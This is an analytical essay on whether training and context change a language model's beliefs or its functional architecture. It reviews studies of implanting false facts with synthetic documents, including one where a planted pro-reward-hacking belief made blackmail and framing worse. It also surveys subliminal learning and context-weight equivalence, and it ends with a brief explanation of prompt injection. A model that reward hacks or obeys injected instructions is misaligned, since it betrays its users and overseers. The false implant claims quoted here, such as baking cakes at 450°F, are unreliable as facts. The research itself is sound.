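| Reading | What belongs to the architecture | What changes when a network learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as stored beliefs | The layout and its arithmetic | What the network believes |
| Weights as architecture | The layout, the arithmetic and the weights | The machine itself |
| Weights as both | No part that we can separate from the beliefs | Both at once |

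### Weights as stored beliefs

If the weights store beliefs, we should be able to add one. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues did this by directly rewriting some of a model's weights. They treated certain layers as a store in which the activations for a subject, such as France, act as a key to a fact about it. To make the model say that the capital of France is Rome, they changed what this key retrieves.

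In its simplest form, the edit adds (*t* − *y*)/(*x*₁² + *x*₂²) times the inputs to the weights. For our unit, the original weights become 0.9 and −0.8, and the output is exactly 1. A single gradient step with η at 0.2 would have given the same result. (The methods that researchers use also try to protect other facts.)

An edited model might name the wrong capital without changing anything else it says about France. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how far implanted facts affect a model's other answers and how well they survive a challenge. They used 24 false claims, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles,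 textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained the model Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually one claim at a time.

The researchers tested whether the false claims spread by giving the trained models tasks to which the claims were only indirectly relevant. The model that had learned about cakes had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly very hot ovens wear out. The trained models mostly used the false claims in such tasks, though less reliably when the claims were absurd. The belief about gravity even affected an estimate of how likely we are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit, a recent method of direct editing, did poorly. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others, and giving it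 more rewordings of the claim didn't help.

Models that only had the claim in their instructions also passed the tests of spread, but they often gave it up when challenged, while the trained models usually kept it. The researchers challenged them by saying that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and by having another model argue with them over four turns. In a separate test, the researchers made a trained reasoning model think for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false claim and the truth while thinking in at most 10 per cent of cases.

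The models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, although a person could learn the same claim from one sentence. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the tests of spread. The varied documents presumably connected the claim with many topics, so a new question was likely to resemble something in them. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar pattern in models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The training changed their answers less as the questions moved further from the original topics, although it still affected a test of gender bias.

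The more probability a model assigned to the false answers before training, the more firmly it believed them afterwards. That initial probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests. People are also harder to persuade of claims they find implausible, and this similarity is one of the better reasons to describe the change as a change of belief.

Other results fit that description less well. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised that these documents were untrustworthy. But training on them still implanted plausible claims almost as strongly as training on documents without the notice, and the notice weakened belief only in the absurd claims. Someone who understood and accepted the notice would have had no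 reason to believe the rest of the document.

People aren't entirely reasonable about this either. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that repeating a statement makes it seem truer, sometimes even to people who know better. So the notice experiment doesn't prove that the models have no beliefs. It does suggest that what the documents say, taken as a whole, doesn't fully explain what the models learn from them. One framing did stop the belief from forming. The researchers trained a model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true, and when they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim.

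Jose and Stastny (2026) asked in *Shallow Beliefs* whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. Earlier research had found that models that learn to cheat on programming tests, a form of reward hacking, may misbehave in other ways. The usual explanation is that models associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable can prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from an implanted belief by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses, and is compatible with good behaviour.

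The model seemed to adopt the belief. It defended reward hacking in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. The researchers then rewarded it for passing deliberately incorrect tests on 103 programming problems, so that cheating would be rewarded. They combined several measures of bad behaviour in other settings, such as blackmailing someone or framing a colleague, into one score. Models with the implanted belief scored from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, and models without it scored from 0.25 to 0.36 over five, so the belief had apparently made behaviour worse. Telling the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable kept the scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

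This is a penetrability test applied to learning. A model that really believed cheating was acceptable should have had less reason to connect it with blackmail. The belief changed what the model learned, but in the opposite direction. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. The researchers concluded that documents can create a new association more reliably than override an old one. If so, the implanted belief could hold up in conversation without replacing the association that guided later learning.

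Treating the weights as nothing but beliefs also raises a more general problem, because it leaves only the layout and its arithmetic to operate on them. A transformer with the same layout and random weights can't work out a bakery's budget from the temperature of its ovens, so the ability to use the belief must also depend on the weights. We could say that the weights hold a program as well as data, as a computer's memory does, but then we need a way to tell the program from the data.

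### Weights as architecture

On the opposite view, training is more like maturation or replacing a chip. The texts produce prediction errors, and these errors change the machine. The best evidence for this view comes from cases where the same texts have different effects for reasons unrelated to their content.

Such cases occur in *subliminal learning*, which Nief, Fu and colleagues studied in small models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one copy of a model to love a certain animal, such as the wolf, and then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained another copy on 10,000 of these examples. When asked about its favourite animal, the second copy sometimes named the same one, although nothing in a list such as 845, 778, 982 gives a reason to prefer it.

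The researchers mostly used LoRA, a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. The *rank* is the width of the thin matrices, and it limits how complicated the addition can be. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an addition of rank 8 requires training only 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Before training, a model called Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent at rank 32 but 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of adding new ones. It also depended on the standard instructions at the start of the prompt, which contain the model's name. Without them, the model trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves in 12.9 per cent of its answers. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, switching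 off the added weights only where the name "Qwen" appeared removed most of the effect.

This resembles the wrong chip in the robot's bin, because whether the model came to like wolves depended on the rank of a matrix, which is not part of the content of any text. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that the phenomenon is more orderly than this implies. It found that traits transferred in clusters, so training on one model's outputs could also shift related traits, and that the clusters appeared across different models and kinds of training data. But even if the effects are related in meaning, the numbers in the training data are still not a reason for them.

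The implanted beliefs are much harder to explain this way. Slocum and colleagues made models believe false claims using many kinds of documents, as well as conversations. The method worked on several families of models, whose different weights need different changes. We know of no physical property that all these changes share. They do share the content of the texts that produced them, so we need that content to explain why they all have the same effect, as with the different warnings of a fire. If the weights were architecture, the architecture would be changing in response to content, which he said it must not do.

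A defender could still divide training into stages, as Pylyshyn did with the robot. The researchers choose documents for rational reasons, the training program does arithmetic, and the result is a different machine. This correctly describes how the weights change, but it doesn't explain why the result matches the content of the documents so well. Training on documents about hot ovens makes a model behave as if ovens are hot, whereas fitting a new chip doesn't make the robot believe the content of its instruction.

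### Weights as both

The same training can affect both what a model believes and how it uses beliefs, so the question may not have a single answer. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe false facts without training a new model for each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, the prompt stated its fact in a specially marked slot. They then used the slot to give the model facts it had not seen in training.

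In one example, the slot contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model "remembered" this date, assumed the year was 2023 and answered 28. The researchers counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did so 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The beliefs were less resistant to argument than those of models trained on a single fact.

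The training had not stored the false date, because no training document was about it. The model had learned a general way of treating whatever was in the slot as something it already knew. This looks more like a change in its machinery than a new belief. But the researchers produced it with the same kind of documents and weight updates that others use to implant beliefs. The result also depended on the learning rate. At the lowest rate they tried, the model accepted false facts only when they were in the slot. When they doubled the rate, it also asserted false facts with no slot in the prompt.

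Conversely, training meant to add one belief can affect the model more generally. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River. We wouldn't expect a person misinformed about one subject, such as cakes, to become worse at recognizing invented rivers. Models may also bring up the implanted subject where it isn't relevant. One model trained on false trial results for a drug mentioned the drug in advice about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

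*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can reveal what the subject was. Slocum and colleagues found such traces even when the model was processing unrelated web pages. Mixing ordinary pages into the training weakened the traces. Similarly, a person who has learned something new may be unusually keen to mention it, but that keenness isn't part of what she learned.

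These results support the view that one change to the weights can alter both the architecture and the beliefs. They don't quite show that the two kinds of change can't be distinguished. Slocum and colleagues could implant a belief with a rank-1 addition to the weights, the smallest that LoRA allows, if they trained on the documents ten times. We can therefore confine the change to a small set of numbers and switch it off. But this separates the new belief only from the original model, and the same numbers may also carry side effects.

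Classifying the effects of training may work better than classifying the weights. Suppose we rewrite the documents to say that cakes should bake at 250°F and change nothing else. If the model then budgets less for oven repairs, that effect follows from the documents' content and should be explained by the model's beliefs. Now suppose we keep the documents and change only the rank or the step size. If the model starts talking about cakes when asked about tax, the change in training settings explains the difference, not the content. This approach keeps Pylyshyn's contrast between two kinds of explanation but gives up his idea that the architecture is a fixed set of operations that we could list separately from what the system believes.

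### Fixed, or only slower to change

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose removing the division between an architecture and its training. They argue that the two are the same kind of process operating at different levels. Each part of a system takes in a stream of information, compresses it into memory, and updates that memory at its own rate.

Behrouz and colleagues describe training as memory, and our single unit shows why. The update added 0.1 × (2, 1) to the weights, which is the input multiplied by the step size and the size of the error. After many updates, the weights equal their starting values plus a sum of past inputs, each scaled by its error, so they are a compressed record of the unit's errors. Behrouz and colleagues call pre-training a form of in-context learning, with the entire training data as its context. This is close to the claim that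 a context can act like an update to the weights.

In their account, a transformer's attention has an infinite update rate, because it responds afresh to every context, while its feed-forward layers have a rate of zero once training ends. The researchers compare such a model to a patient who remembers the distant past but can't form new lasting memories. To fill the gap, they designed a system called Hope, which has several blocks of memory that change at different rates. Part of Hope also learns its own rule for updating itself.

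Pylyshyn required that functional architecture not change in ways that follow from the content of what someone has learned. This requirement doesn't depend on speed, so even if Behrouz and colleagues are right, "fixed" did not simply mean "slow". An anaesthetic can alter how someone's mind works within a minute without changing it through anything the person has learned, while a religious belief may last fifty years. Pylyshyn himself noted that beliefs can be extremely hard to change, because changing one may disturb many others, and he thought this was why scientific beliefs take so long to shift.

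In a transformer, likewise, the weights that help it complete a repeated name and those that help it name the capital of Australia are all fixed once training ends. We therefore can't use the fact that they don't change to show that the first ability is a general skill and the second a piece of knowledge.

Differences in the speed of change still help us explain a model's behavior. To explain why a model changed its answer during a conversation, we can treat the weights as fixed and look at what the user said. To explain why training changed its answers, we can treat the layout and the update rule as fixed and look at the training texts. In each explanation, one thing stays fixed while another varies, which is a large part of what Pylyshyn wanted from an architecture. But he wanted the same thing to stay fixed in every cognitive explanation, and here it depends on the timescale we are interested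 in. In a system like Hope, even the weights may change during a conversation.

We could test one of Hope's slower blocks by telling the system that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and then removing the conversation from its context. If the block has changed so that the system now plans for Thursday, and would have planned for Friday if we had said Friday, the block is storing what we said. By Pylyshyn's standard, the architecture alone doesn't explain that part of the system's behaviour, even if the block rarely changes.

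## Whether context changes the architecture or only its input

Most language models do not change their weights during a conversation, though a system like Hope may. One copy of a model can answer thousands of people in unrelated conversations. So the simple view is that the layout and weights are the machine, and the context is data for it. In the notation of the penetrability test, a new prompt changes only *R*, and *A* stays the same.

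This view assumes that we can distinguish the machine from its data. Some recent mathematical results seem to undermine that assumption, because they let us move the whole effect of a context from the activations into the weights.

### Turning a prompt into a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied a single block of a transformer, which consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward layer. In the simplest version, the feed-forward layer receives a list of numbers from attention and begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, *W*. Let *a* be the list that attention produces for a token with no context, and *c* the list it produces with the context. The researchers proved that the block gives the same output if we remove the context and add the following change to *W*:

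Δ*W* = *W*(*c* − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

Here *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row, and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries.

Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and attention gives (1, 0) without the context and (1, 2) with it. With the context, the layer computes 1×1 + 1×2 = 3 and 0×1 + 2×2 = 4. To get the same result without the context, we change *W*. We first multiply *W* by the difference the context made, (0, 2), which gives (2, 4). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (4, 0), which is the change to add to *W*. Dividing by the sum of the squares of (1, 0) has no effect here because that sum is 1.

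| | Attention gives | Rows of the weight matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the context | (1, 2) | (1, 1) and (0, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Without it, after the change | (1, 0) | (3, 1) and (4, 2) | (3, 4) |

The rest of the block receives the same numbers in both cases, so its output is the same too.

The change has rank one, because each of its rows is a multiple of (1, 0). It is also the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The formula resembles the direct edit that made a model name Rome as the capital of France, except that the target here is whatever the layer would have computed with the context.

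If we supply the context one token at a time, each token implies a further change in the weights, and we can write the series of changes as steps of gradient descent. This means little by itself, as Dherin and colleagues point out, because any series of changes can be written that way with a suitably chosen loss. But they also gave transformers examples of a linear function in the context, asked for its value at a new point, and compared the implied weight changes with those from actual training on the same examples. The two sets of changes pointed in similar directions and reduced the error in much the same way.

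In real models, the output of attention also bypasses the feed-forward layer and is added to that layer's output, so changing *W* can't reproduce the context's whole effect. Dherin and colleagues put the remainder into a constant that the block adds last. Google's Gemma models have no such constant, but *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) shows that we can instead change a list of scaling factors, make rank-one changes to two matrices, and repeat this through all the layers.

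They tested the method by asking Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. A copy with altered weights and no prompt chose the same token as the prompted model at every step when the calculation used 32-bit numbers. With less precise 16-bit numbers, the two agreed 87.5 per cent of the time, and a more stable version of the method raised this to 100 per cent. The method also worked on another model, Falcon, and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original theorem to every position in the text and every block, with a different weight change for each position.

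### Why this is only weak equivalence

A prompt can be equivalent to new weights without giving the model a new architecture, even if the weights belong to the architecture, because "equivalent" here means only that the prompt and the new weights produce the same outputs.

Dherin and colleagues stress that in ordinary use the computation with altered weights is "never performed on the hardware". Goldwaser and colleagues did perform it, but to find the new weights for each token, they first had to run the original model on the full prompt and record its activations at every layer. The altered model could therefore produce a token only after the original model had already done the computation for it.

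A description can predict a device's outputs correctly and still be wrong about its architecture. When we enter 2 + 3 into a pocket calculator, for example, we could say that "add 3" is built into it and that it receives only the 2. This kind of description gives the right answer for every sum, but pressing the 3 doesn't change how the calculator is built.

The required change also differs from one token to the next. In the example above, suppose that attention gives (0, 1) for a second token and that the context turns this into (1, 1). The formula now gives a change with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). A single matrix with rows (2, 1) and (4, 0) would serve both tokens. But if the context turns a third token's (1, 1) into (1, 2), the change must add (1, 2) to the result. This matrix adds (3, 4) instead, so no fixed change of weights works for all three tokens.

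Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for the fixed weight change that best approximated the prompt's effect across many queries. In a one-layer model trained on linear functions, a change fitted to 100 queries also gave a good approximation for new ones. A fixed change like this more plausibly makes a new machine, but the prompt alone doesn't produce it, since someone has to calculate the new weights and install them.

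The theorem holds even for a transformer with random weights. Such a model learns nothing useful from its prompt, yet a rank-one change to its weights can still reproduce the prompt's effect on its output. So the theorem alone can't show that anything like learning has taken place.

The two models aren't complexity equivalent either. With ordinary attention and a 10,000-token prompt, the original compares each new token with all 10,000 prompt tokens. The altered model makes no such comparisons, but its weights are out of date as soon as it has produced one token.

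Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many changes to the weights would give the same output. In the first example, the second column of the change could contain any numbers, because the second entry of (1, 0) is zero. If the prompt had altered the architecture, it should have made one particular change out of these. John Anderson raised this difficulty about mental representations, but here we can inspect the weights and see that they have not changed.

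### Words rearranged on a grid

A model's activations give better evidence that a context can reorganise it. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They traced a random path through the grid, one square at a time, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words along it. Any word next to the list's last word on the grid was a correct continuation.

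The researchers averaged the activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the list was long enough, the plot looked like the grid, though somewhat squashed at the edges. They also placed words on a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as we might expect of two fruits, but in a later layer they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

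To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the sum

*E* = Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²,

taken over all pairs of neighbours *i* and *j*, where *h*ᵢ is the average activation for word *i*. The sum gets smaller as the activations of neighbouring words get closer. It reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. The improvement also didn't follow the curve we would expect if the model were only copying pairs of words it had already seen.

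The days of the week were harder to rearrange because Llama already represents them in a circle in their usual order. When the researchers put them on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual circle remained in the two strongest directions, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order when predicting the next day.

The same weights produced the old and new arrangements, and the new one depended on the content of the list. If we put the words in different squares, we should get a different pattern of activations that makes sense given where we put them. By the penetrability test, then, these patterns are representations, although a change in how a model encodes "apple" could look like a change in the functional architecture, since Pylyshyn included the ways of encoding information in it. The ordinary order of the week also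 persists in the model, which is consistent with this, because a person who learned a scrambled order for a game wouldn't forget the usual one.

### Facts that reverse during a conversation

The position of a word in a game should change with context, but whether something is true seems a better candidate for a fixed part of the code. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with each of the two answers filled in. They found a direction in the activations that separated true answers from false ones.

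The researchers measured how well the direction worked by the margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the margin is 3. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −3.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it two reversed answers as examples made the margin negative. The direction may only have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one, so the researchers fitted another direction that also worked on opposite day.

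They then replayed longer conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the power of chakras, which are centres of spiritual energy in some Indian traditions, and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The researchers got a similar result when they held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself.

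Gemma's answers changed along with its activations:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

A good argument might change a person's mind during a conversation, but a few turns of talk about chakras provide very little evidence for them. The researchers also replayed a debate in which two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The direction reversed and recovered depending on which side was speaking. The same change would occur in someone who found every speech convincing and in an actor reading both parts.

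Another experiment supports the comparison with an actor. After a science-fiction story about a language model that becomes conscious, the margin shifted much less than it had after the conversations. The subject was similar, but the model was cast as the story's author rather than as the conscious machine. Lampinen and colleagues take these results to mean that the model was playing a role and its underlying knowledge had not changed.

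Role-playing still needs a semantic-level explanation. To play a believer in chakras, a system has to use what the conversation reveals about the character and work out what such a person would say. This resembles Pylyshyn's account of what people do when they imagine a flying speck. The need for a semantic-level explanation therefore doesn't settle whether the model has come to represent that chakras have spiritual power, or only that the speaker thinks so.

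The results count more against the idea that a direction in the activations has a fixed meaning. If the direction means "true" at the start of a conversation and "false" at the end, then the code has changed with the content. But the direction may always have stood for something like "what this speaker would accept", in which case the label "factual" fitted only while the speaker was an honest assistant. The debate is consistent with this. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and they measured the activations after supplying the answers, so we don't know whether the model uses this direction to choose what to say.

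### Counting what is in the picture

The penetrability test is easier to apply to a component with a definite job. *Vision-language models* accept images as well as text. In the usual design, a network called the vision encoder turns the image into lists of activations, which enter a transformer with the text.

The encoder in this design is impenetrable to the prompt's text because its designers gave it only the image as input. Many models also put the image before the question. Since each position in the transformer usually draws only on earlier ones, the question can't alter the image's activations there either.

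Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied two models that accept text before the image. They asked, for example, how many shapes were red, then tried to tell from each shape's activations whether the question applied to it. They could do this well in the middle and later layers, but did no better than chance without the question. When they added the activation pattern for "relevant to the question" to a blue cross, the model counted the cross as one of the green shapes.

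Telling the models to focus on shape or colour also strengthened their representation of that property. This is much like directing attention, which Pylyshyn accepted that beliefs can do. It doesn't show whether new information can correct a mistake about what is in the image.

Vision language models often miscount when a familiar image has been altered. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on altered versions of familiar images, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models counted correctly only 17.05 per cent of the time. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that counted correctly in 138 normal pictures. After the researchers changed the number of items in those pictures, the model still gave its original answer for 131 of them.

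Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and an altered one, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People who saw each picture for a few seconds scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. In about three quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture itself seems to cause the error.

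The researchers then told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. A process that used this information properly would not rely on the usual number, so it should make far fewer of these errors. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8 per cent. In a separate test, letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

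This is a little like the Müller-Lyer illusion. The model learned in training that rabbits have two ears, and this fact affects its answer even when the prompt contains a good reason to set it aside, so the fact doesn't behave like a premise the model can drop.

But a warning may be a poor way to convey the message. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used worked examples in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, for instance, they might show the model a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, with the correct count for each. They balanced the answers in the examples where they could, so that a model couldn't improve just by favouring a common number.

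With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model improved by 27.2 points on altered images but only 2.9 on normal ones, across five tasks that included counting and naming colours and shapes. In counting, it gained 29.4 points on the altered images and lost 6.3 on the normal ones. Smaller versions gained less, and shuffling the labels in the examples hardly affected their results, so they were probably making little use of what the examples showed.

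In the larger models, context can change how the whole system counts, even though the weights stay the same. The change is also reasonable, because accurate counts of strange animals are a good reason to look carefully at the next one. But a person would have needed only one sentence to get the message. If examples work much better than a sentence with the same message, the form of the information matters as well as its content, which Pylyshyn took as a sign that content is not the whole explanation. We would need a direct comparison to be sure, because the two studies used different pictures and mostly different models, and 16 examples contain more information than a general warning.

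Models also make the opposite mistake, sometimes letting the image override stored knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that five models answered general-knowledge questions well with a normal picture, but their accuracy fell to between 17.7 and 55.7 per cent with an altered one. The models in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) could usually name the colour of "this strawberry", but gave wrong answers about the colour of "most strawberries" when shown an oddly coloured one. Part of the problem may be that these models make too little use of the question when choosing between the image and stored knowledge.

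### Illusions that survive the truth

The closest match to Pylyshyn's procedure is an experiment on visual illusions, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026). Watanabe drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and gave two Claude models different amounts of information about them. When asked for the physical fact, such as which line was actually longer, the models gave the illusory answer at most 13 per cent of the time. When asked which line *looked* longer, they gave it 71 to 89 per cent of the time, even though the prompt had just told them the lines were equal.

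The wording may have encouraged this, because "Even so, which line looks longer?" seems to require choosing one line. Watanabe therefore included versions with the illusion reversed, so that a model that merely preferred the top line would choose the illusory side half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with thinking on, chose the illusory side in 85 per cent of the cases where it named a side.

Watanabe also told the models, falsely, that the line on the other side was slightly longer. Sonnet usually agreed when the picture contained no illusion, but when there was one, the models usually still named the illusory side.

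These answers survive new information just as human illusions do, but the models may be giving the answer that people would give, since their training data presumably includes a great deal about illusions. They reported the Kanizsa triangle, which people see between three notched discs, in at least 90 per cent of cases even when the notches faced outwards and no triangle was visible. Watanabe concludes that the data can't distinguish impenetrability from learned descriptions of how such figures look.

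This is Pylyshyn's tacit knowledge explanation in a new setting, except that the models would be using knowledge about sighted people. A useful test would be an illusion that works on people but that nobody has described. If the models' answers showed it too, knowledge of the literature couldn't be the reason.

### Running another machine's program

A context can also describe a machine for the model to imitate. In December 2022, the researcher Jonas Degrave asked ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, the window in which people type commands to a computer. ChatGPT listed files, ran short programs and kept track of the changes he made, although no such computer existed.

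A much smaller machine makes it easier to see what is happening. Suppose a prompt describes two counters, A and B, and gives this program:

1. If A is 0, stop.
2. Take 1 from A.
3. Add 1 to B.
4. Go back to step 1.

Chater and Oaksford described a slow method of adding counters A and B that takes 4A + 1 steps, where A is the counter's starting value. If A starts at 3 and B at 2, a model that writes down each step will finish after 13 steps with B at 5. We would therefore mostly learn about the counters from timing the written working, not about the transformer that emulates them.

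Prompts can describe far more powerful machines. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed that a language model connected to an external memory could run a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He used only prompts, without changing the model's weights. The following year, he and his colleagues did it without the external memory, by describing a universal machine with 2,027 rules for rewriting a string of symbols and checking that Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly.

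For Pylyshyn, a virtual machine differed from the original machine only in its initial state, and a prompt also sets a model's initial state. By his standard, then, the right prompt creates a functional architecture, though only for the program that runs on it. "Add 1 to B" is a primitive operation for the program with the counters, but the transformer needs many operations to carry it out.

Context can be data and still be part of the architecture. The Python interpreter is a file that the processor reads, but it is also part of the machine on which a Python program runs. Whether something counts as data or as part of the machine depends on which program we want to explain.

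But an interpreter protects its operations much better than a prompt does. Normally, nothing that a Python program stores in a list will change how Python adds. A language model receives the rules and the data in the same context, so a sentence in the data may change the rules. If the starting value of B came with a note that step 3 now adds 10, the model might finish with 32 instead of 5. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in web pages and emails that a model reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. The operations of a machine made from a prompt are therefore penetrable in a way that Pylyshyn's fixed architecture is not.

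A model might also print what such a machine usually prints without following the rules. We can check by changing step 3 so that it adds 2 to B, then running the program again. If the model finishes with B at 8, it is probably following the new rule. If it still finishes with 5, it has probably recognised a familiar way of adding and given the usual result, as it might say that a three-legged peacock has two legs.
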